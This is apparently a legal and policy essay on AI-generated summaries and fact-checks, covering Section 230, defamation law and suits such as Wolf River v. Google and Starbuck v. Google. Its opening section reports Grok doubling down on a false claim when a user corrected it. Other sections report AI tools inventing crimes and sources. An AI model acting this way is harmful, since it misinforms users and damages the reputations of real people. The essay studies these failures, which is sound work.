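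Users who challenge a wrong answer from Grok may not get a correction. After a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026, Grok said that a genuine video of the aftermath was from Pakistan in 2014. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) describes how one user pointed out that the footage Grok had cited looked different from the video. Grok replied that the two were identical and that there had been no strike on an Iranian school. It told some other users that the video came from Kabul in 2021 and others, correctly, that it came from Minab.

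When an author gets an AI answer about their post corrected, only that answer changes. Grok answered 312 questions about an AI-generated video of a wrecked Israeli airport that spread in June 2025, sometimes giving opposite verdicts within the same minute. The man who uploaded the video insisted it was real and tagged Grok, which contradicted him. But DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

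### Whether instant answers are worth having

The best argument for instant answers is that they can leave readers better informed. In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-checks, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

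Chatbots can also bring human fact-checkers' work to people who would never visit the fact-checkers' websites. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 560 answers in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, during the first 40 days of the 2026 war with Iran. The answers were in 17 languages, and many were about the Minab school. ASL19 runs Factnameh, and its count doesn't show how many of the answers were correct. Still, few fact-checkers could reply in 17 languages themselves.

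Other chatbots have also done well on known falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and found that the chatbots handled them surprisingly well. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had already fact-checked those stories.

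Speed matters most when a story is new, which is also when a chatbot has the least information. Grok's answers about the airport video improved once the Community Note appeared, and Grok cited the note 67 times, but by then anyone looking at the post could read the note. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after its fact-checks came out. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) gives examples in which Grok's answer changed with the wording or language of the question.

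Instant answers from Grok might also weaken Community Notes, which take longer to appear. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. They found that note requests, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that estimate in the three months after Grok's launch. On individual posts, however, Bobek and colleagues found that more questions to Grok did not significantly predict fewer note requests or fewer helpful notes. People may still have lost interest in Community Notes as a whole, although AI note writers have since increased the supply of notes.

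Much of the damage comes from Grok giving a verdict when the evidence does not support one, though it sometimes declines to judge. In June 2025, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's answers about the post and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. Such answers seem to be rare, since Wack and Warren found that Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered questions about.

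## Whether Section 230 protects a platform's own summary

Grok wrongly traced a photograph of a starving girl posted by Aymeric Caron to Yemen, an error that appeared in neither Caron's post nor users' questions. In the United States, the first issue in a lawsuit against a platform over such text is whether Section 230 protects it. If so, most civil claims fail at the start, however bad the mistake; otherwise, the person suing still has to prove their case.

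### The statute and the three-part test

The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, known as Section 230, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity at least partly responsible for creating or developing the information. The same text can therefore have several information content providers, including the platform.

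Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, but it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. If a user sues for copyright infringement over a summary of her post, for example, Section 230 will not block her claim.

Courts usually split the rule into three requirements, which Judge Richardson (2022) set out for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.* A company seeking protection must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information came from another information content provider. The company has the burden of proof because Section 230 is a defence, as the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint* (2026) noted in a suit against Meta.

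Social networks and search engines easily meet the first requirement. A defamation claim meets the second because it seeks damages for publishing something false, though some other claims don't meet it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that in early cases about the design of generative AI systems, courts have applied ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230. But in a defamation case over an AI summary, the parties will mostly dispute who provided the information.

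### The argument against protection

The argument that Section 230 does not cover a platform's own summary has four steps:

1. The lawsuit is about the summary, not the post.
2. The platform's system composed the summary.
3. Anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information is a provider of it.
4. The platform is therefore a provider of the summary, which means that the summary was not "provided by another".

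Whether a lawsuit is about the summary or the original post depends partly on who is suing. If a summary says that Ruth, the nurses' defender in the earlier example, expressed a view she never expressed, the platform cannot blame her post, because the false statement is not in it. A person whom someone else's post is about is in a weaker position. If a user falsely accuses a builder of theft and the summary repeats the accusation, the builder can object to the summary's wording, but the platform can reply that the harmful information is the accusation, which the user supplied. Section 230 does not define "information", so it is unclear whether a new sentence repeating an old accusation counts as new information.

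A platform would find it harder to deny that its system composed the summary, though it might point to the user who asked for it. Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer whose article The Regulatory Review summarizes, reads Section 230 as protecting generative AI companies because their output stems from users' input and prompts. This argument is somewhat persuasive when a user tells a chatbot to write an insult. It does not apply to Instagram's titles or the Klay Thompson item, which no user requested, and a user who asks whether a photo is real has not supplied the answer.

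*This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) considers whether a chatbot could itself be the other information content provider. The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in 2023 that immunity for AI libel would leave the victim with nobody to sue. It is also odd to call a language model a "person or entity". But an outside model supplier is clearly an entity, so a platform that buys its summaries has a better argument for immunity than one that generates them itself. Even then, the platform may be partly responsible if it chose the posts and wrote the instructions.

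The remaining question is what it means to create or develop information "in part". The broadest reading would cover someone who fixes a typo.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, rejected that broad reading in a case about Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for a room. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings they saw. Fair housing groups sued. Writing for the majority in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, Judge Kozinski (2008) held that a website develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", and that merely adding to the content is not enough.

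The site had no immunity for its questions, or for the profiles and filtering based on the answers. It did have immunity for the discriminatory remarks some users wrote in a blank box for describing themselves, because it had neither required nor encouraged those remarks.

In Kozinski's first example, a website operator who trims a user's message for length keeps immunity if the cuts are unrelated to what makes the message unlawful. In his second, an operator who removes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses immunity, because the edit makes an innocent message libellous. An AI summary trims for length to an extreme degree and can easily omit a "not" in the process.

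In an earlier opinion in the same case, *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (Kozinski, Reinhardt and Ikuta, 2007), Kozinski wrote that Section 230 protected the site when it displayed the answer "I will not live with children" as "no children please", because the meaning was materially the same. The housing groups also alleged that the site displayed a blank answer as "no children please", and he wrote that the site would have no immunity for doing so if this was true. The opinion is no longer binding because the 2008 decision replaced it, but a judge could compare a post with an AI paraphrase in much the same way.

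Courts have tended to protect platforms when their software only sorts or delivers what users write. In Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group (2019), the Ninth Circuit protected a social network's group recommendations and notifications. Villanueva quotes the court's description of them as "content-neutral tools used to facilitate communications". A summary feature differs from those tools because it replaces users' words instead of delivering them, though a platform could still describe it as neutral, since it treats a joke and a crime report in the same way.

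Not every court would go as far as Dyroff. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, contrasts Dyroff with Anderson v. TikTok, in which the Third Circuit held in 2024 that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. If recommending a user's video can fall outside Section 230, there is a stronger case for excluding a sentence that the platform's own software wrote. However, using AI does not alone remove protection. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a federal court in California held that X remained immune when it used AI to moderate posts.

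### Snippets, star ratings and background reports

Older cases about search results show that Section 230 can protect an automated excerpt even when it is badly misleading. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google result placed Colin O'Kroley's name next to the words "indecency with a child". His case had nothing to do with children, but it came after one that did in a list of Texas court decisions. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had displayed someone else's text with only minor automated changes.

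Courts have also protected some automated tools that change the form of users' information. In Kimzey v. Yelp (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that averaging users' ratings into a star score did not make the score Yelp's own content. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), the D.C. Circuit protected search engines that turned vague location details from scam locksmiths into points on a map.

These are useful precedents for platforms, but an AI summary involves more than copying or calculation. Readers understand roughly how a business got 3.5 stars, but they cannot tell from "Customers find him unreliable" how many customers complained or whether any of them used that word.

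Henderson is closer to an AI summary because the defendant, Public Data, condensed other people's records into reports about individuals, which it sold. According to the complaint, it took criminal records from public authorities, removed identifying details about the charges and replaced them with its "own internally created summaries". It did not look for errors or respond to requests to correct them. Robert McBride did not get a job he applied for after the employer used Public Data's report about him. He alleged that the report's account of his criminal history was misleading and incomplete.

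The Fourth Circuit let McBride's claims about accuracy proceed because Public Data had plausibly helped provide the improper information. Mondaq's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* explains that the way the company summarized and omitted details could count as a material contribution. This reasoning is unfavorable to platforms because selective omission is also a common fault in AI summaries. But the court assumed the allegations were true, and McBride sued under a credit-reporting law, not for defamation.

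### AI-written advertisements

In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss Bouck v. Meta Platforms under Section 230. The plaintiffs were investors who had lost money to scammers promoting a nearly worthless stock through groups advertised on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that Meta's AI software had generated some of the false statements in the advertisements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

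Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week. The tool produced versions of that line but also added "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

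A platform might object that a summary is still "provided by another" because the post's author supplied the material. The ruling also answers this objection, since Seeborg reasoned that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating the ads, both Meta and the scammers had provided them. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) quotes him as saying that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but may not "create the information itself" and keep its immunity.

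On the same day, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta had amplified scam ads. Section 230 covered the amplification because the scammers alone had written the false content. Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), which discusses both cases, suggests that, on one reading of the Bouck ruling, Section 230 may not cover new material that a model produces, as opposed to material it repeats word for word.

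In June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in Bouck because federal securities law barred state-law claims of that kind. He had found that the investors plausibly alleged that Meta's software wrote the false statements, but he never decided whether it did.

### The case for protecting a faithful summary

A platform can admit that its software wrote a summary and still claim protection under Section 230. It can argue that, under the material contribution test, it loses protection only if the software's wording adds to what makes the text unlawful.

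Suppose a user named Dana falsely posts, "Lee Marsh took my $4,000 deposit for a new roof and never came back. He's a thief." The platform's summary reads, "Dana says roofer Lee Marsh stole her $4,000 deposit." Everything in the summary that could damage Marsh's reputation was already in Dana's post. Section 230 would protect the platform if it showed the post itself to ten million people, so it would be strange if the platform became liable for showing them a shorter version attributed to Dana.

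Parts of the Roommates.com decision support this argument. Kozinski wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, partly to spare websites from "costly and protracted legal battles". Judge M. Margaret McKeown, dissenting in part, went further and argued that Congress had meant to protect the organization and analysis of other people's content, including the profiles that the majority left unprotected.

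The definitions in Section 230 also help the platform a little. The services eligible for protection include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense of the word. But this wording helps to decide which companies meet the first requirement and does not settle who provided a particular text. A company can be both an eligible service and a content provider.

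The argument also has a gap. Kozinski used the material contribution test to interpret the word "development", and he insisted that creating content was a separate way to lose immunity. A court could therefore decide that the platform created the sentence about Marsh and deny immunity without applying the test. Bouck does not resolve this problem, because the AI text in that case allegedly added new false claims.

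The argument for protection is much weaker when a summary invents or reverses a claim. The fans who joked about Klay Thompson's bricks were not accusing him of vandalism, so X could not blame them for the accusation in its trending story. Smaller changes can have a similar effect. If Dana had written only that Marsh "hasn't come back yet", the word "stole" in the summary would be the platform's own accusation.

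A summary can contribute to a libel by accident. A platform might object that its software's error was unintentional, whereas Kozinski's operator deleted "not" deliberately. Whether the platform was careless matters to the defamation claim, but it does not change who wrote the false words.

### Five texts about a roofer

The table applies these rulings to five invented texts about Marsh, who has stolen nothing and has no criminal record. The results are predictions, since the cases above leave room for disagreement.

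| Text | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim excerpt | "Lee Marsh took my $4,000 deposit for a new roof and never came back." | Platform protected |
| Faithful paraphrase of a defamatory post | "Dana says roofer Lee Marsh stole her $4,000 deposit." | Uncertain, but the platform has a good argument |
| Paraphrase that reverses the author's view | Omar posts, "Lee Marsh did not steal my deposit." The summary reads, "Omar says Lee Marsh stole his deposit." | Platform not protected |
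| Merged summary of many posts | Three of forty commenters accuse Marsh of keeping a deposit. The summary reads, "Customers say Marsh keeps their deposits." | Platform probably not protected |
| AI note drafted by an outside developer | "Lee Marsh has a conviction for theft." | X probably protected, but not the developer |

The excerpt is ordinary trimming for length. It leaves out the word "thief", which if anything makes the accusation milder. An excerpt could still lose protection if the cut reversed the meaning, for example by shortening "I don't believe Lee Marsh is a thief" to "Lee Marsh is a thief". The platform could cite O'Kroley, but in that case Google had placed two unrelated entries together rather than cutting a sentence in half.

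If the platform dropped the words "Dana says" from the faithful paraphrase, Marsh could argue that the platform had contributed to the harm, because readers may trust an unattributed statement more than an angry post.

Omar's case is very close to Kozinski's example of the missing "not". Both Marsh and Omar have reason to complain, and the platform cannot tell either of them that the accusation came from Omar's post. Marsh has the more obvious defamation claim.

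It is harder to tell whether Section 230 protects the merged summary. The platform could compare it to Yelp's star score and point out that three customers did make the accusation. But none of them said that Marsh generally keeps people's deposits, and the summary leaves out the other 37 commenters. A court might find Riganian v. LiveRamp (2025) a better comparison. Eric Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) quotes that court's finding that LiveRamp was the information content provider of dossiers it compiled about people. Crowell & Moring also warns platforms that a summary of user reviews may count as new content.

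X has a much better claim to immunity for the outside developer's note. X would be hosting text written and submitted by somebody else's program, much like the uploaded fake video in Villanueva's example. X screens such notes and decides which to display, but Section 230 has traditionally protected decisions about what to publish. The developer could not use the same defence because it would be a provider of the note.

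X's position would be weaker if the developer's program used Grok to write the note, and weaker still for notes by X's own Community Writer. Contributors rate all these notes before the public sees them, but their ratings do not change who wrote them. A user who reposts any of the five texts has a separate defence, because Section 230 protects users as well as services when they pass on information from others.

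### What the courts have left open

In August 2026, Crowell & Moring called the use of Section 230 to defend AI features that evaluate, transform or summarize content "an issue of first impression", meaning that courts had yet to decide it. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* also reports that no court has explicitly extended immunity to generative AI's output. Judge Adams's July 2026 ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* does not settle the question, because Google's motion to dismiss rested on three other arguments.

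An appeals court may take some time to answer this question. In another August 2026 ruling, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Nguyen (2026) held that the Ninth Circuit did not yet have jurisdiction over Meta's appeals from decisions that had partly denied it immunity, and dismissed them. A platform that loses on Section 230 early in a case there may therefore have to keep litigating before it can appeal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* for making lawsuits over users' speech harder to end early. Disputes over summaries may be quicker to resolve than most because a judge can compare a post directly with its summary.

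To win under Section 230, a platform has to describe a summary as other people's information, which would conflict with claiming First Amendment protection for the same summary as its own speech. Crowell & Moring's second client alert, *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026), warns that features that add to users' content or generate new output from it could lose both protections.

### Proposals to narrow or extend protection

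Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" for a company whose chatbot creates unlawful content, according to Brown. His opinion doesn't bind the courts, but the lawyer Graham Ryan made a similar prediction about AI that materially contributes to content, according to The Regulatory Review. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing about Bouck, expect that if other courts follow Seeborg, platforms will lose protection for advertising text their AI tools produce.

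Scholars and lawyers who favour some protection disagree about what form it should take. Shaheen thinks the current text already shields AI companies, but he considers that protection too broad and harmful. He would grant immunity only to companies that take steps to prevent harm. Veronica Arias argues that an AI company is not the speaker because all of its content comes from third parties. She wants Section 230 applied flexibly, with policymakers rather than courts taking the lead. Her argument works better for an accurate paraphrase than for an invented conviction, which no third party supplied.

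Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, believes chatbots fall outside Section 230 because their output expresses their developers' editorial choices, but she expects the law will eventually need a new immunity designed for generative AI. She finds it hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. That reasoning would help the company when someone manipulates Grok into producing a libel, but it applies little to a notification summary that misstates an ordinary message.

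In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed denying Section 230 protection to generative AI. Their bill did not become law. Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because companies, especially small ones, might withdraw useful tools to avoid the legal risk. She would leave the details to the courts. For summaries, a blanket exclusion would be simpler, since nobody would have to argue about whether the platform materially contributed to the harm. But it would deny immunity for the accurate summary of Dana's post as well as the reversed summary of Omar's. A narrower amendment could protect attributed summaries that add nothing harmful to the original, and Shaheen's condition could require platforms to check each one against the post before showing it.

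## What a defamation claim over an AI summary requires

When Section 230 does not apply, a claim over a false accusation is usually for defamation. American states word its elements differently, but the claimant generally has to prove that the platform made a false and damaging statement of fact about her, that somebody else received it, that the platform was at fault, and that she suffered harm.

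### The statement and its readers

A defamation claim requires a statement that evidence can prove false. In the roofer example, "Lee Marsh has a conviction for theft" qualifies because court records would disprove it. Marsh could not sue over "Marsh's roofs are ugly" because that is an opinion.

Even an accurate summary of Dana's post would spread her false accusation that Marsh stole her deposit. Adding "Dana says" does not remove the platform's risk of liability, because someone who repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who started it. Small errors don't make a statement false for the purposes of defamation if its gist is true.

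Proving what an AI summary contained can be harder than proving what a newspaper printed, because two people who type similar questions may get different text, and that text may change within an hour. Claimants therefore need dated screenshots. In Starbuck v. Google, a suit over chatbot answers, the claimant listed 22 outputs by date.

He also had to show that other people had received them, because text that only the claimant has seen is not published in the legal sense. Judge Adams noted in that case that courts presume somebody read an article in a circulated periodical. An item on X's trending list is much like such an article, but an answer in a private chat window may have had only one reader. The platform's logs might show who received what, but a claimant can usually get them only in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and only if the case gets that far.

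Harm is easiest to prove when a customer cancels an order and explains why. Under a doctrine called defamation per se, some states presume harm from certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime. The First Amendment limits this presumption. Under Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), a private person who proves only negligence in a matter of public concern can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and distress as well as lost money.

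### Fault when software wrote the words

A private person like Marsh usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the platform did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone who takes a leading part in a public controversy can count as a public figure on that subject, so prominent people who post about contested issues may have to prove actual malice.

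The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that actual malice means knowledge or recklessness on Google's part, not the AI's. Under the precedents Adams applied, the claimant must ultimately prove the state of mind of the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication, such as a reporter or editor at a newspaper. Nobody at a platform normally reads an AI summary before users do, so there may be no employee who knew a particular sentence was false.

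A complaint to the platform can help prove fault, because employees who read it know about the error, but the software may later produce a different error about the same person. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he complained that month, and he alleges that Google privately apologized. He alleges that in September 2026 an Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google's knowledge that he was not a murderer does not prove that anyone there knew he was not a kingpin. However, Keene also alleges that an Overview repeated the life sentence claim in June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, which would be much stronger evidence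 of fault.

Other traditional evidence of malice fits AI less well. Courts treat a reporter's invention of a source as a sign of malice because the reporter knows the source is fake, but a language model can invent a source without anyone at the company knowing. Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI fabricated sources still counted in his favour with Adams, who had to read his complaint generously at that stage.

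Negligence is a better fit than actual malice because it depends on the precautions a company took. A jury could ask whether a careful company would have checked accusations of crime against the cited pages before showing them, or how quickly it should have removed a false one after a complaint. It could also consider that the company knew its summaries were sometimes wrong, though that general knowledge does little to prove actual malice about a particular sentence.

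### When the misreported post author sues

The main precedent for a misquoted author is Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in an article by the journalist Janet Malcolm, including one in which he appeared to call himself an "intellectual gigolo". The phrase was not on her tapes. The Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a speaker's words is not knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. The Court considered it immaterial that the article quoted Masson as saying a name "sounded better" when he had said he "just liked" it. It left the "gigolo" quotation for a jury to decide, and Malcolm eventually won.

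The Court recognised two ways in which a false quotation can damage a reputation. It can attribute a damaging factual statement to the speaker, such as a confession to a crime. It can also make her appear to hold an attitude she does not hold, even if the quotation states nothing false about the world. An author whose post is misreported is more likely to suffer the second kind of injury.

Most AI summaries paraphrase, however, and the Court relied partly on the fact that readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words. Readers expect less precision from a paraphrase. The line that Gemini altered and presented as a quotation from Radio France is therefore closer to Masson than an Instagram title is, but a court would still have to find that the alteration changed the meaning and damaged somebody's reputation.

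Many misattributions would fail on reputation alone, as this comparison of earlier examples suggests.

| What the AI text implied | Possible injury to the author | Would it support a defamation claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Chapman was posting about another company's game | Readers overlook his own game | No, since there is nothing shameful about liking another game |
| Jeff VanderMeer was giving advice on feeding rabbits | Embarrassment | No |
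| Ruth admitted that she was wrong about vaccine mandates | Former allies stop trusting her | Probably not |
| A father accused drug companies of exporting the country's ibuprofen | He seems reckless | Probably not |
| A woman mocking an anti-immigrant slogan meant it sincerely | She loses friends or her job | Possibly |

Ruth could argue that people who still oppose the mandate now think less of her. Many courts accept that a statement can be defamatory if it damages someone's reputation among a substantial and respectable minority. But changing one's mind about a public policy is ordinary, so a judge may not consider a false report of it defamatory.

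The woman mocking the slogan has a better claim, especially if the summary plainly attributes racist words or beliefs to her. A platform might reply that calling someone racist is an opinion, but what she wrote is a matter of fact, and the original post would help to prove it. If the post can reasonably be read two ways, however, the platform can argue that its summary was not false.

Google attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia in one of the Overviews Keene complains of. He alleges that the Wikipedia article did not contain it. If he is right, Google misrepresented Wikipedia's editors as well as him, but only he has an obvious defamation claim.

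### Claims that do not depend on reputation

False light is a privacy claim for people who have been publicly portrayed in a false and highly offensive way. It does not require damage to reputation, so it would suit an author who mainly objects to having a repellent view attributed to her. But the portrayal must be widely publicised, which would exclude most private chatbot answers, and the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. The requirement that the portrayal be highly offensive also rules out VanderMeer's rabbit title and probably Ruth's supposed change of mind. Some states, including New York, Texas and Minnesota, do not recognise the claim.

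The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows claims for false endorsement, which is a false suggestion that a person approves of, or is connected with, goods or services. A reviewer might bring such a claim if one of Reddit's AI product overviews named her as recommending a vacuum cleaner she had criticized. She would need a commercial interest in her name or reputation, which most people who post reviews do not have. Chapman comes closer because Instagram's text made his post appear to promote a rival game, though Meta was not selling that game and he would have to show that he lost business because of the mistake. Section 230's exception for intellectual property law might allow a false endorsement claim even where the platform is immune from defamation claims.

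Consumer-protection law considers what a company led users to believe about its product. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Villanueva argues that these tests suit Grok's fact-checks better than a rule about publishers, because a platform can imply through its design that a tool is reliable without promising accuracy.

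In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission challenged a company's advertised accuracy figures for an AI detection tool, alleging that the company lacked evidence for them. The commission also reopened and set aside a 2024 judgment in another AI case, saying the judgment "unduly burdens AI innovation". Its willingness to act may therefore depend on who runs it.

Section 5 offers little to an individual post author, because only the commission can enforce it and it protects users who relied on a summary, not the person whose post was misreported. State consumer laws sometimes let private parties sue, and a solar company in Minnesota has added such a claim to its defamation suit against Google.

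### Wolf River Electric v. Google

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, searched for the company on Google and found an AI Overview stating that it was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company. Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC vs. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces that Overview and several others.

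The text varied with the search. Someone who searched for a settlement read that the attorney general had sued solar lenders "including Wolf River Electric" and obtained judgments returning more than $300,000 to consumers. Wolf River does not lend money. Another search returned text describing a lawsuit against Wolf River filed in March 2024. A lawsuit was filed that month, but against four lending companies. Google's autocomplete also suggested "lawsuit" to people who had typed only Wolf River's name.

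The first Overview cited four sources: a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees, a customer review, the attorney general's announcement of a 2022 lawsuit, and a radio station's report on it. According to Wolf River, none reported that the attorney general was suing the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that none mentioned Wolf River at all, but the complaint alleges this only about the announcement and the radio report. Google's software may have combined complaints about Wolf River from one source with a lawsuit against other companies from another, much as browser summaries merge two speakers. A reader who noticed the links but didn't open them would have had more reason to believe the false statement.

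Wolf River has unusually good evidence of harm. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract and mentioned lawsuits he had found on Google. Another withdrew from a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had assured him that the Google text was false. A non-profit organisation cancelled two projects worth about $174,000, citing lawsuits by the attorney general. These cancellations total roughly $364,000. The company puts its total losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, and it will have to prove that Google's text caused them.

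The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier AI libel suits because Wolf River seems to be a private figure with specific financial losses. As a private figure, Wolf River would have to prove negligence, not actual malice. Google responded that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. But PPC Land reports that a search on 11 November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued Google, still produced a statement that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. If so, the fix was incomplete, which could help Wolf River prove negligence.

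A dispute over which court should hear the case has slowed it. Google wanted a federal court, and a defendant has thirty days to request one after learning that a case qualifies. Wolf River's letter claiming $24.7 million reached Google on 14 March 2025, but Google did not make the request until 9 June. In the latest reported development, on 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline. He did not decide whether Google had defamed anybody.

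### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck v. Google concerns a chatbot's output, and the alleged falsehoods did not come from anyone's post. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that between August and October 2025 Google's AI tools falsely said, among other things, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, had been accused of raping a minor and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of this was true. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

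The 22 outputs Starbuck is suing over all date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard, an earlier chatbot, into Gemini. Claims Journal nevertheless described the ruling as one about Bard. Starbuck did complain about Bard in 2023, and he uses those complaints as evidence that Google had been warned.

The first of Google's three arguments was that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs. He replied by citing an output from the AI that put the number of users given false information about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was calling the AI unreliable while relying on its output. This is a fair point, since chatbots can invent numbers as well as crimes. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. She also relied on Starbuck's account of two people who had asked him about output they had received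 from Google's AI.

Google also argued that Starbuck had not alleged facts showing actual malice. Its legal department had received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first disputed output came on 14 August. The court did not have the letters, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. She held that they might have described the same accusations, and that the people who received them might have been responsible for correcting the AI. Starbuck also cited a chatbot's statement that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

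On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law, unlike Delaware law, does not presume harm from defamation. Adams held that this difference did not matter at this stage, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that someone who believed the accusations would attack him or his family.

Delaware's rules made all of this easier for Starbuck. A complaint there survives if success is possible, whereas a federal court would require success to be plausible. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer consider the state's approach unusually permissive. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output "can be defamatory", so Adams did not have to decide whether it can. Starbuck may now seek evidence from Google, but he has not proved anything. His lawyer acknowledged that the two people who approached him would probably have to be named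 and questioned under oath.

### Disclaimers and whether readers believe the text

Google relied heavily on Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT was summarizing someone else's document, but the journalist had requested the summary in a chat, and no platform had attached it to a post.

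The Georgia court considered whether a reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact and whether the journalist who read it did. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist did not believe the accusation. PPC Land quotes Judge Tracie Cason's rule that a statement is not defamatory if its reader "does not subjectively believe it to be factual". There was also no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to know this output would probably be false.

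Adams distinguished Walters mainly because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, when it knew which warnings the journalist had seen. In Starbuck, no evidence yet showed what disclaimers accompanied the outputs. Delaware law also does not require that the recipient believed the statement, so the result might differ from Walters even with a complete record.

Wolf River's customers are harder to dismiss than the journalist in Walters because they apparently cancelled contracts over what they had read. The company also alleges that one Overview's disclaimer appeared only to users who clicked "Show more". It read, "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." Someone choosing a solar installer may not think she is seeking legal advice, and nothing in the disclaimer indicates that the lawsuit might not exist.

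Google has used the same defence for its AI Overviews in Illinois. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports its argument to a federal judge there that ordinary users would not take an Overview as fact, given the disclaimers. In Keene's case, Judge Thomas Durkin ruled in September 2026 that whether a disclaimer had appeared was a disputed fact, and let part of the suit proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. (A Munich court has considered disclaimers under German law.)

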